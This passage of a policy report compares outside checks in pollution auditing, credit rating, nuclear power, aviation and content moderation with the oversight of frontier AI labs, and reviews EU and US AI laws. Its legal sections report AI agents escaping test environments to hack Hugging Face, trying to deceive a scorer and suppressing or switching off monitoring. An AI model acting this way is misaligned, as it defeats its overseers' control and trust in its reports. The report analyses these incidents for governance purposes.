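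| Checks on the auditor | Very few | A second team repeated 20% of the readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

Towards the end of the study, the researchers sent the second team to a sample of factories audited under the ordinary rules. Auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59% of the second team's readings were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the second team's.

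Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard. In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules and reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms volunteering. The factories also polluted less, by 28% on average according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the trial.

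Nearly all of that reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that accurate audits changed behaviour mainly where owners had reason to fear punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit by more than ten times, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was small.

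The trial can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them all together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. Some false reporting continued, and the researchers warn that the second team might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

Gujarat's regulator approved the reform in 2012 and put it into practice in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. Factories still pay for their audits, but the price is fixed and software now assigns the auditors, so factories can no longer choose their own.

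AI labs could copy much of this by paying into a common fund, letting a third party assign the evaluators, and having a second team repeat a sample of the work. Random assignment would be harder because only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had 34 audit firms in the trial's second year. Evaluators also need time to learn how a lab works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases.

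Measurement is a bigger obstacle. Gujarat's limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent teams with the same instruments should get similar results. No comparable number exists for a model's tendency to deceive its developers, so two teams could disagree even if both were honest. The Gujarat regulator could also close a factory, but a lab that gets a bad report from an evaluator it invited mainly faces bad publicity.

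### Ratings paid for by the borrower

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but since the 1970s the large agencies have mostly charged the borrowers who issue the bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) switched in 1974, after its rival Moody's had done so. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P was the stricter of the two while investors paid it. After the switch, its ratings rose to Moody's level, but only for bonds where it had more to gain from leniency, such as those likely to bring in high fees.

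*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), however, found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors. Both findings can be right if borrowers share more information with an agency they hire than with the public. AI evaluators face the same trade-off between access and independence, because they see confidential records only at a lab's invitation.

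The conflict of interest did far more damage when banks began packaging mortgages into complicated securities. The three largest agencies' annual revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating such products, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to 9,029 mortgage securities worth $869 billion. It later downgraded 83% of them by value, according to official hearing figures published in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*.

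The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 financial crisis for the US government, called the credit rating agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown". It blamed pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, flawed computer models, too few staff and the lack of meaningful public oversight, so changing who paid would not have been enough. It also noted that rules sometimes required investors to use the ratings, which guaranteed demand for them even when they were poor. A law that accepted any evaluator's approval of an AI model could similarly create demand for poor evaluations, because labs would look for the most lenient evaluator.

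Congress considered radical reforms after the crash but left them out of its main financial law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Insurance Journal (2011) reported. It required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study a system in which an independent body would assign credit rating agencies to the riskiest type of product. The SEC was supposed to set up that system unless it found a better one, according to Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*. In December 2012 the SEC sent Congress a report that gave three options and recommended a roundtable, according to the law firm Orrick. The SEC never created the assignment system.

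Issuers still pay for most ratings, and similar complaints have returned. In June 2026, researchers at Columbia Business School found that unpublished ratings of private loans systematically understated risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026). Some of the rating agencies dispute the study's method. Insurers hold about $481 billion of assets with unpublished ratings, Private Equity Wire reported.

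The long delay is a reason to settle now how AI evaluators get paid, while few companies depend on that income. A large industry of paid evaluators would have good reason to resist losing its clients. An SEC rule bars a credit rating agency from rating a client that provides 10% or more of its annual revenue, and in March 2026 the SEC refused to exempt an agency called Egan-Jones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026). There are so few frontier labs that an evaluator that depended on their fees would exceed that limit with almost every client.

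### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's nuclear plants responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which a presidential panel had recommended, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches the operators at work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards and rates the plant. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but makes sure that the industry's chief executives know how their plants compare. A document from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, describes an unusual arrangement in which the industry oversees INPO but has also given it the authority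 to press individual members to change. NRC chair Ho Nieh told E&E News that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

Companies accept this partly because of money. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if one plant has a serious accident, the owners of all the others must help pay for the damage. The commentator Devanney argues that this made the owners each other's insurers, and that insuring a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible. The industry's mutual insurer has also used INPO's ratings to set premiums, so a poor inspection costs the owner money even if no accident follows.

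Peer pressure sometimes worked only with the regulator's help. INPO spent years warning Philadelphia Electric about its Peach Bottom plant, with little result. The company could ignore the warnings much more easily while the plant was running and earning money. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism of the management to the company's board, and the president and chief executive both left within months.

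The United States has had no comparable nuclear accident since 1979, but INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules and operators improved their training. INPO and the NRC also both missed the problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

AI labs have some of the same reasons to watch each other, since a disaster at one would probably lead to public anger and new rules that affect all of them. Peer inspection would also ease the shortage of evaluators, because many of the people who best understand frontier models work at rival labs. Labs do learn from each other's accidents, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face break-in.

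But nuclear companies risked little by letting each other inspect their plants, as most of them sold electricity in separate regions. An inspector from Google who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would see training methods worth billions of dollars. Labs could avoid this by sharing incident reports and using inspectors who have left the industry. They would still lack the mutual liability that made each nuclear company care about the others' plants, and a regulator with the power to shut them down, as the NRC can shut a nuclear plant. When officials considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the co-chairman of the official inquiry said that any such body should supplement strong federal regulation.

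### When Boeing's staff certified its aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design, but it has never had enough engineers to check all the details. For decades it has authorised some of the manufacturers' employees to do part of the work on its behalf. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this role, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

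The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the pilots could not regain control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Investigators for the US House transport committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had seen signs of the danger years earlier. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, a delay that could have destroyed a real aircraft. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. Boeing later made the software more powerful, and some FAA officials responsible for the aircraft did not learn of the change.

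These employees worked for both the FAA and Boeing, and Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. An earlier version of the system gave company engineers in this role more protection because the FAA appointed them and they reported directly to the agency. Under the arrangement Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose them and they reported to its managers.

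Delegation can work. Flying became very safe during the decades when the FAA relied on it, and company engineers usually know a design better than any official could. Congress kept the system in its December 2020 reform, but required the FAA to approve the people Boeing selects and made it illegal to interfere with their work.

A government that wanted to certify AI models would face the same shortage of experts and would probably be tempted to rely on labs' own safety staff. Boeing's experience suggests that the government should then have a say in hiring and firing those staff, and that a lab that changes a model after testing should have to tell the officials who relied on the tests. Such disclosure matters more for AI than for aircraft, because labs often adjust a model and its safeguards until shortly before release, and sometimes afterwards.

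Aviation has other advantages that AI labs can't easily copy. Its rules require that a failure that could destroy an airliner happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, which gives engineers a numerical target. Public investigators examine every major crash and publish their findings. The FAA also grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, though only after most other countries had acted.

### Meta's Oversight Board

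Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt by a technology company to bind itself to an outside panel. Meta, then called Facebook, proposed it in 2018 during a crisis over privacy, election interference and the company's role in human rights abuses, according to *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight*, by the Board's co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) describes the Board as 20 experts from around the world whose decisions on individual posts bind Meta. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to but may reject.

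Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for its Oversight Board in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a decision, so the Board has more protection than any AI evaluator. But the money will run out, and Meta decides whether to provide more.

By July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations, and by its own count Meta had adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026). Yoshino and Lemos are both members of the Board. The 75% is hard to interpret because it includes partial adoptions and counts a small change in wording the same as a major change of policy. Still, Meta was free to ignore every recommendation, so even a much lower figure would show some influence.

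Brookings' *Facebook's Oversight Board makes an imperfect case for private governance* argues that the company gave its Oversight Board the hard individual cases but kept the far more important power to set policy. Events have mostly supported this view. In 2021 the Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but told the company to replace the indefinite ban with a definite penalty, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the Board later criticised it for acting hastily.

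The Board has also had trouble getting information. In 2021 it complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that shielded prominent users from ordinary enforcement. The complaint came after the press revealed how large the programme was.

Yoshino and Lemos recommend that AI companies create similar bodies with irrevocable funding, published decisions, a duty to act, and members who serve fixed terms and can be removed only for cause. They find that Anthropic's trust falls short of this standard. These features could protect the members of any expert board at a lab, and a company could adopt them without a new law.

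The Board's binding power is less useful as a precedent. Meta agreed to be bound by rulings on whether to restore or remove individual posts, and each ruling has almost no effect on the company. The Board can take up to 90 days over an ordinary case because a delay usually does little harm. A panel that ruled on AI models would have to decide before release, with billions of dollars at stake, and would see too few cases a year to build up precedents as the Board has. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reported that no other company had so far publicly shown interest in using the Board.

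### Foundations that own companies

The OpenAI Foundation's control of a large company is unusual in the United States, but foundations have controlled large companies in northern Europe for generations. Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk are Danish examples. Foundation-owned companies account for an estimated 5–10% of Denmark's economic activity, so researchers have enough of them to compare with other firms.

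Companies owned by foundations seem to do at least reasonably well. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) used the accounts of the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that those owned by foundations performed slightly better than the rest. Later work has generally found that they make similar profits to other companies, grow more slowly and carry less risk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* found that foundations keep their companies for longer than other owners do. Their companies also borrow less, replace managers less often and score higher on an index of long-term behaviour.

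Some of these measures are ambiguous. A foundation that rarely replaces managers may be patient, or it may be too comfortable to remove bad ones. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms* (2023) points out that directors with less interest in profit may supervise managers less closely, and that a company may run short of capital if it can't sell shares to the public. A capital shortage is a much worse problem for an AI lab than for a brewery, and the need to raise money was a major reason OpenAI restructured.

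Selection makes the foundations' own effect even harder to measure. Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has become profitable, so companies that failed early never became foundation-owned. An owner who makes such a gift also probably ran the business cautiously before. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* describes a project to match foundation-owned companies around the world with similar ones under other kinds of owner. Matching can account for size and industry, but not easily for the founder's character. The Carlsberg Foundation is also funding the project and has an interest in the result.

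Novo Nordisk is a recent example of a foundation using its power over a company, in which it holds about three-quarters of the votes. In October 2025 the company's chair and six other directors announced that they would leave after disagreeing with the foundation about how quickly to renew the board, and the foundation's chair became the company's chair the following month. OpenAI's Foundation has a similar right to replace directors. But the Danish foundation acted because the company was losing ground to a competitor, and it wanted the business to compete harder.

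Danish foundations also have firmer legal support, because a founder can't take the gift back and a state authority supervises the foundation. Even so, *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) concludes that the model depends on good governance "that cannot be taken for granted". The research measures profits, debt, growth and how long managers stay, but not whether a foundation has ever given up a large profit to protect the public, as OpenAI's foundation would have to do if it halted an important model.

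## What outside checks does the law require?

INPO, the American nuclear industry's own inspector, had the most influence when a federal regulator could shut down the plant INPO was criticising. The European Commission has had a comparable power over AI since August 2026. It can test the most capable models and order companies to withdraw them. The American laws written for frontier AI give no official that power. California requires labs to publish their safety policies and report serious accidents, and New York will require the same from January 2027. Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit starting in 2028.

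| | Duty to publish | Duty to report to government | Outside evaluation | Order to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Summary of training data, and sometimes of safety documents | Serious incidents | The Commission may test a model. A voluntary code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | The Commission may restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| California | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | Critical incidents within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | None required | None |
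| New York, from January 2027 | As in California | Critical incidents within 72 hours, and summaries of risks from internal use | None required | None |
| Illinois, from 2027 and 2028 | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | As in New York | Yearly audit from 2028 | None |
| US federal law | None | None | Voluntary review | None |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, which is a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it as an adversary would), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Act itself lets the developer do all the testing.

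The call for outsiders comes from the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show it another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

Signatories to the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators, who have no veto, test their models for systemic risks. This requirement has two exceptions. Signatories can skip outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment. They can also skip it if they search early and find nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. The first exception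 makes sense for minor updates and should rarely help a lab with its most capable new model. The second is more worrying because so few organisations can do the work.

The Commission can enforce the Act's duties itself. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a lab doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the Commission will usually use these powers after release.

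The Commission may soon use them. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of their test environments and gained access to other organisations' systems.

*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act doesn't apply to such incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that wording fits a planned trial better than an escape from a test that was supposed to be isolated.

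The Commission's better argument is that the Act's duties for models with systemic risk cover risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with the main training run. That reading is persuasive for a model the company later sells, but less so for a research model it scraps. If the lawyers win, the EU's strongest powers will not apply to the stage where the worst known accidents of 2026 happened.

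### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the bill text reproduced by the law firm Sidley.

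SB 53 leaves the content of the framework to the company. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. They must describe their approach to using outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. A lab can change the commitments it has published, but breaking one that is still in force can cost it up to $1 million.

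New York's RAISE Act was stronger when legislators first passed it in 2025. That version required developers to put in place "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", and signed it that December after legislators agreed to change it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

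Hochul had a point, since judges would have struggled to decide which risks were unreasonable. But as a result, both states' laws require a lab only to follow the safeguards it has chosen, even if those safeguards aren't good enough.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* goes further than California's act in some ways. It raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee the labs. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement covers only matters such as ownership, addresses and contacts, and nobody checks the model before accepting the statement, so the requirement falls short of a licence.

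The narrow definition of a reportable incident is a bigger weakness. Under the New York act, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts only if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls, it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, but a similar incident in 2027 might still be reportable because hundreds of them tried to deceive the scorer during a test of hacking, not of deception. The lab would be the first to decide whether the incident was reportable, however, and could argue that the risk of catastrophe had not increased. The EU's code is clearer on this point. Its signatories agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks, within five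 days.

### Illinois and the first compulsory audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Most of it follows the California and New York laws, but its audit requirement is new. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the audit will work.

From January 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and take no copies.

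The auditor then reports whether the lab has substantially complied with the law's requirements, describes any important deviations and assesses the lab's internal controls, including how much authority it has given the senior staff responsible for safety. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy. If a lab promised outside testing but skipped it to meet a launch date, the audit should reveal this.

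An audit would not reveal that a lab's promises were too weak. The audits confirm that companies comply with what *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) calls "their own standards", so a lab with an undemanding framework can pass easily.

The lab also chooses and pays its auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the reform there. The Illinois act forbids paying for a good result, but an auditor who writes a harsh report can still lose next year's contract. The act doesn't require that auditors be assigned at random or that a second team repeat their checks.

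Labs may have few auditors to choose from at first. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that traditional auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the required independence. The law firm advises developers to start looking for an auditor now.

A lab that skips its audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. The rule covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is at most about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The fine is trivial for the leading labs, and a bad audit doesn't prevent them from releasing a model. They will probably worry more about the publication of audit results than about the fine.

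### Washington and the Paris Call

No federal statute requires outside checks on frontier models. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a government review of new frontier models, but taking part is voluntary. CAISI, the federal body that tests models, also relies on the companies' cooperation.

In the same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which includes incident reporting. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI. Neither had become law by early December, and bills that don't pass lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027.

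Congress has also considered overriding state AI laws. It dropped one proposed ban on state AI regulation in 2025, and 36 state attorneys general wrote to oppose another attempt later that year, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General's Office). If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the United States would have no rules written specifically for frontier labs.

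The main international promise of 2026 is voluntary too. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

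The promise to test when appropriate adds little, because each signatory can decide for itself when testing is appropriate. The alerts could help more, since Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed one.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The most forceful American response to the break-in so far relies on much older and broader law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September 2026 as part of a formal investigation (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states also demanded explanations from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company.

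Part of the case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27.

Bonta also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights that a whole community shares. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the complaint cites OpenAI's own finding in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring.

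OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major lab had identified. He also cited OpenAI's published technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards. His first point is fair about the accidents, but it doesn't address the charge that OpenAI gave the public an incomplete account.

Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the total would be only $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every user whom OpenAI misled. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

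The request for a court order matters more because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests models. SB 53 gives no state official that power. But the state has to persuade the judge first, and it filed the case four months after the attack. California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI had given Bonta's office regular meetings with the people overseeing safety, but those meetings did not prevent the break-in.

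If the deception claim succeeds, labs will have more reason to keep their safety promises, but also a reason to promise less. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring them to publish a framework, though they can still make the framework vague.

### Licensed private auditors

Some reformers want governments to license private organisations to check AI models, which would increase the supply of evaluators without requiring the state to hire them all. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the general idea, in which the government decides what results it wants and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to achieve them.

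State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed a version for California in February 2025. His bill, SB 813, would have worked like this in its original form:

1. A private organisation applies to the attorney general with a plan for testing models and keeping their risks acceptable. If the attorney general approves, it becomes a "multistakeholder regulatory organization" for three years and can then apply to renew.
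2. A developer that wants a certificate takes its model to one of these organisations.
3. The organisation certifies the model if the developer has met its requirements for reducing risk. It can withdraw the certificate if the developer stops meeting them.
4. If somebody later sues the developer over an injury or damage to property, the certificate helps the developer defend itself.
5. The attorney general can revoke the organisation's licence, for example if it loses its independence from the industry, ignores its own plan or certifies a model that causes serious harm.

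Participation would be voluntary, and the main benefit to developers would be protection in court. But where no regulator can stop a release, the fear of lawsuits is one of the few legal reasons for a lab to be careful, and a certificate would reduce that fear. Offering this protection is therefore worthwhile only if certificates are hard to get.

Competition could make certificates easy to get. Suppose one licensed organisation takes three months to examine a model and usually demands expensive changes, while another takes three weeks and demands almost nothing. Both certificates give the same protection in court. A lab racing its rivals will go to the second organisation, and the first must then relax its requirements or lose its income. Banks shopped for credit ratings in much the same way before the 2008 financial crisis.

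The threat of losing a licence is meant to prevent this. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless certifier could have a clean record for years. To catch the leniency before a disaster, the attorney general would need a separate team to retest certified models regularly. If the state also set a demanding minimum standard and chose which certifier examined each model, certifiers could still compete to find cheaper and better tests.

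### OpenAI's federal blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes mandatory national checks. CAISI would write standards for outside assessors and certify those who meet them. The most capable labs would then undergo periodic technical assessments of areas such as internal AI use, monitoring and progress towards self-improving AI. A separate annual audit, like the one in Illinois, would check whether each lab was following its own framework.

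OpenAI does not ask for a general exemption from lawsuits in return. The main benefit to labs would be a single set of rules, because Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, it would also test the most capable models before public release. It could recommend changes but not block a launch, and the lab would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, the lab could release the model without penalty.

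The blueprint's proposal on incident reporting now looks too narrow. It covers incidents "involving deployed models", but the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed seven weeks after publishing the blueprint, happened during internal tests. The state laws that Congress would override do cover incidents during internal use, if they are serious enough. The periodic assessments would fill some of this gap, but they would not replace a duty to report an accident within days.

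The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a line-by-line critique under the same title. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that the audited company would hire and pay its auditor, and suggests rotating auditors and having someone else select them. Khan is more worried about timing, because Congress could abolish the state laws in one vote, but CAISI would need years to develop its tests and certify enough assessors. Labs might face neither set of rules in the meantime.

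OpenAI's text partly addresses this, because it would override state law only if the federal framework is "in place". Congress could strengthen that condition by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is working.

Khan also criticises the rule on missed deadlines, under which the system "binds least when capacity is thinnest". A lab could launch when CAISI was too busy to examine its model. Khan suggests a limited extension instead, which seems a sensible compromise because it would protect labs from indefinite delay without rewarding them for overwhelming the agency.

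### A government assessor

Khan questions whether the United States needs a private assessment industry. The government relies on certified private assessors to check the security of cloud services that federal agencies use, because there are too many services for officials to check themselves. But there are only about five frontier labs, so government staff could assess them directly. Khan thinks this might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent.

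A government assessor would not depend on the labs for fees or invitations, and it could use classified knowledge about weapons and hacking that a private firm would struggle to get. But it would have to recruit from the labs, which pay far more, and some of its staff would expect to return to them. Khan estimates that the draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and sees expert salaries as a tighter constraint than computing power. A government may also be a poor judge of companies whose models it buys or that it has political disputes with.

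Whoever assesses a model, someone must still decide whether a bad result stops its launch. Eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. OpenAI would leave the decision with the developer, partly to avoid creating a single gatekeeper. That concern is reasonable for ordinary products, but when a model could cause a catastrophe, OpenAI's approach leaves the public relying on disclosure before release and on lawsuits afterwards, which would come too late to prevent mass deaths.

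Oversight could use both private and government assessors. CAISI, for example, could run a pooled system like Gujarat's, assigning private teams to the labs and sending its own staff to repeat part of the work. New York and Illinois will already charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, so a compulsory fee to fund this system would not be new.

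## How could decisions be shared among experts?

Under current law, the lab that builds a model decides whether to release it. Reformers have therefore proposed ways to share the decision with others, including outside experts, the lab's own safety staff, its whole workforce and the general public. Almost all of these proposals depend on the lab's consent because no law requires labs to adopt them.

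### A board of outside experts

A company that wants a board of experts to review its conduct has to decide what the board will do, what legal form it will take, who will sit on it, how it will make decisions and what resources it will have. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier discuss these choices in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023). They don't recommend a single design because they think the best one depends on the company.

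The board could advise the directors, help assess risks, check how the company manages them, interpret the company's ethical principles, or hear from whistleblowers. It could also review each release, which comes closest to sharing the decision.

A board's power depends mainly on its legal form. An internal board consists of employees, who can easily find out what is going on, but management can disband it. DeepMind had such a committee, which played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. An external board is a separate organisation whose contract with the company can make its decisions binding. Schuett and colleagues point out that even then the board can't force the company to obey. The worst legal consequence of ignoring a decision is liability for breach of contract. A lab that expects billions from a launch might choose to pay, though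 it would be harder to pay its way out of a right written into the company's charter.

The contract must also specify whether the company's directors can overrule the experts. One option is to let them do so only by a majority at least as large as the experts had.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee choose the board's first members, who then pick their successors. The company should not be able to remove members for the substance of a decision. It should also pay for the board indirectly and well in advance, as Meta does for its Oversight Board. Finding members with enough time is harder. Axon, which makes Tasers, paid its ethics board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and the board held two official meetings a year. Nobody could examine a frontier model properly on that schedule, but few qualified people are free to do the job full-time.

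In June 2022, nine of the 11 members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Axon paused the project amid the outcry. The board had no power to stop the company, but its members' willingness to resign publicly probably helped persuade it to pause. But the drone was still only a plan, so pausing it cost Axon far less than shelving a finished model would cost a lab.

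### Safety staff whom the chief executive cannot dismiss

Most directors work part-time and depend on management for information. Schuett and colleagues argue that directors need an independent ally inside the company, and that internal audit can fill this role. Schuett has separately proposed that labs copy the "three lines" model from banking. The teams that build and run AI models manage the risks they create, and a separate group of risk managers sets limits and challenges them. Internal auditors, who report to the directors, check whether both groups are doing their jobs.

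An internal auditor might have helped OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. The company's monitors were not running on its cyber evaluations, and an auditor could have discovered this by comparing a sample of tests with the monitoring records, without understanding what the agents were doing. But auditors mostly check whether a company follows its own rules, and they can't stop a release.

Companies can also set up a risk committee without making anyone responsible for particular risks. One company assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had a Frontier AI Governance Board of four senior managers, including the general counsel and the head of technology risk. The company scored 90% for having a management-level risk committee, but 0% for naming the owners of particular risks.

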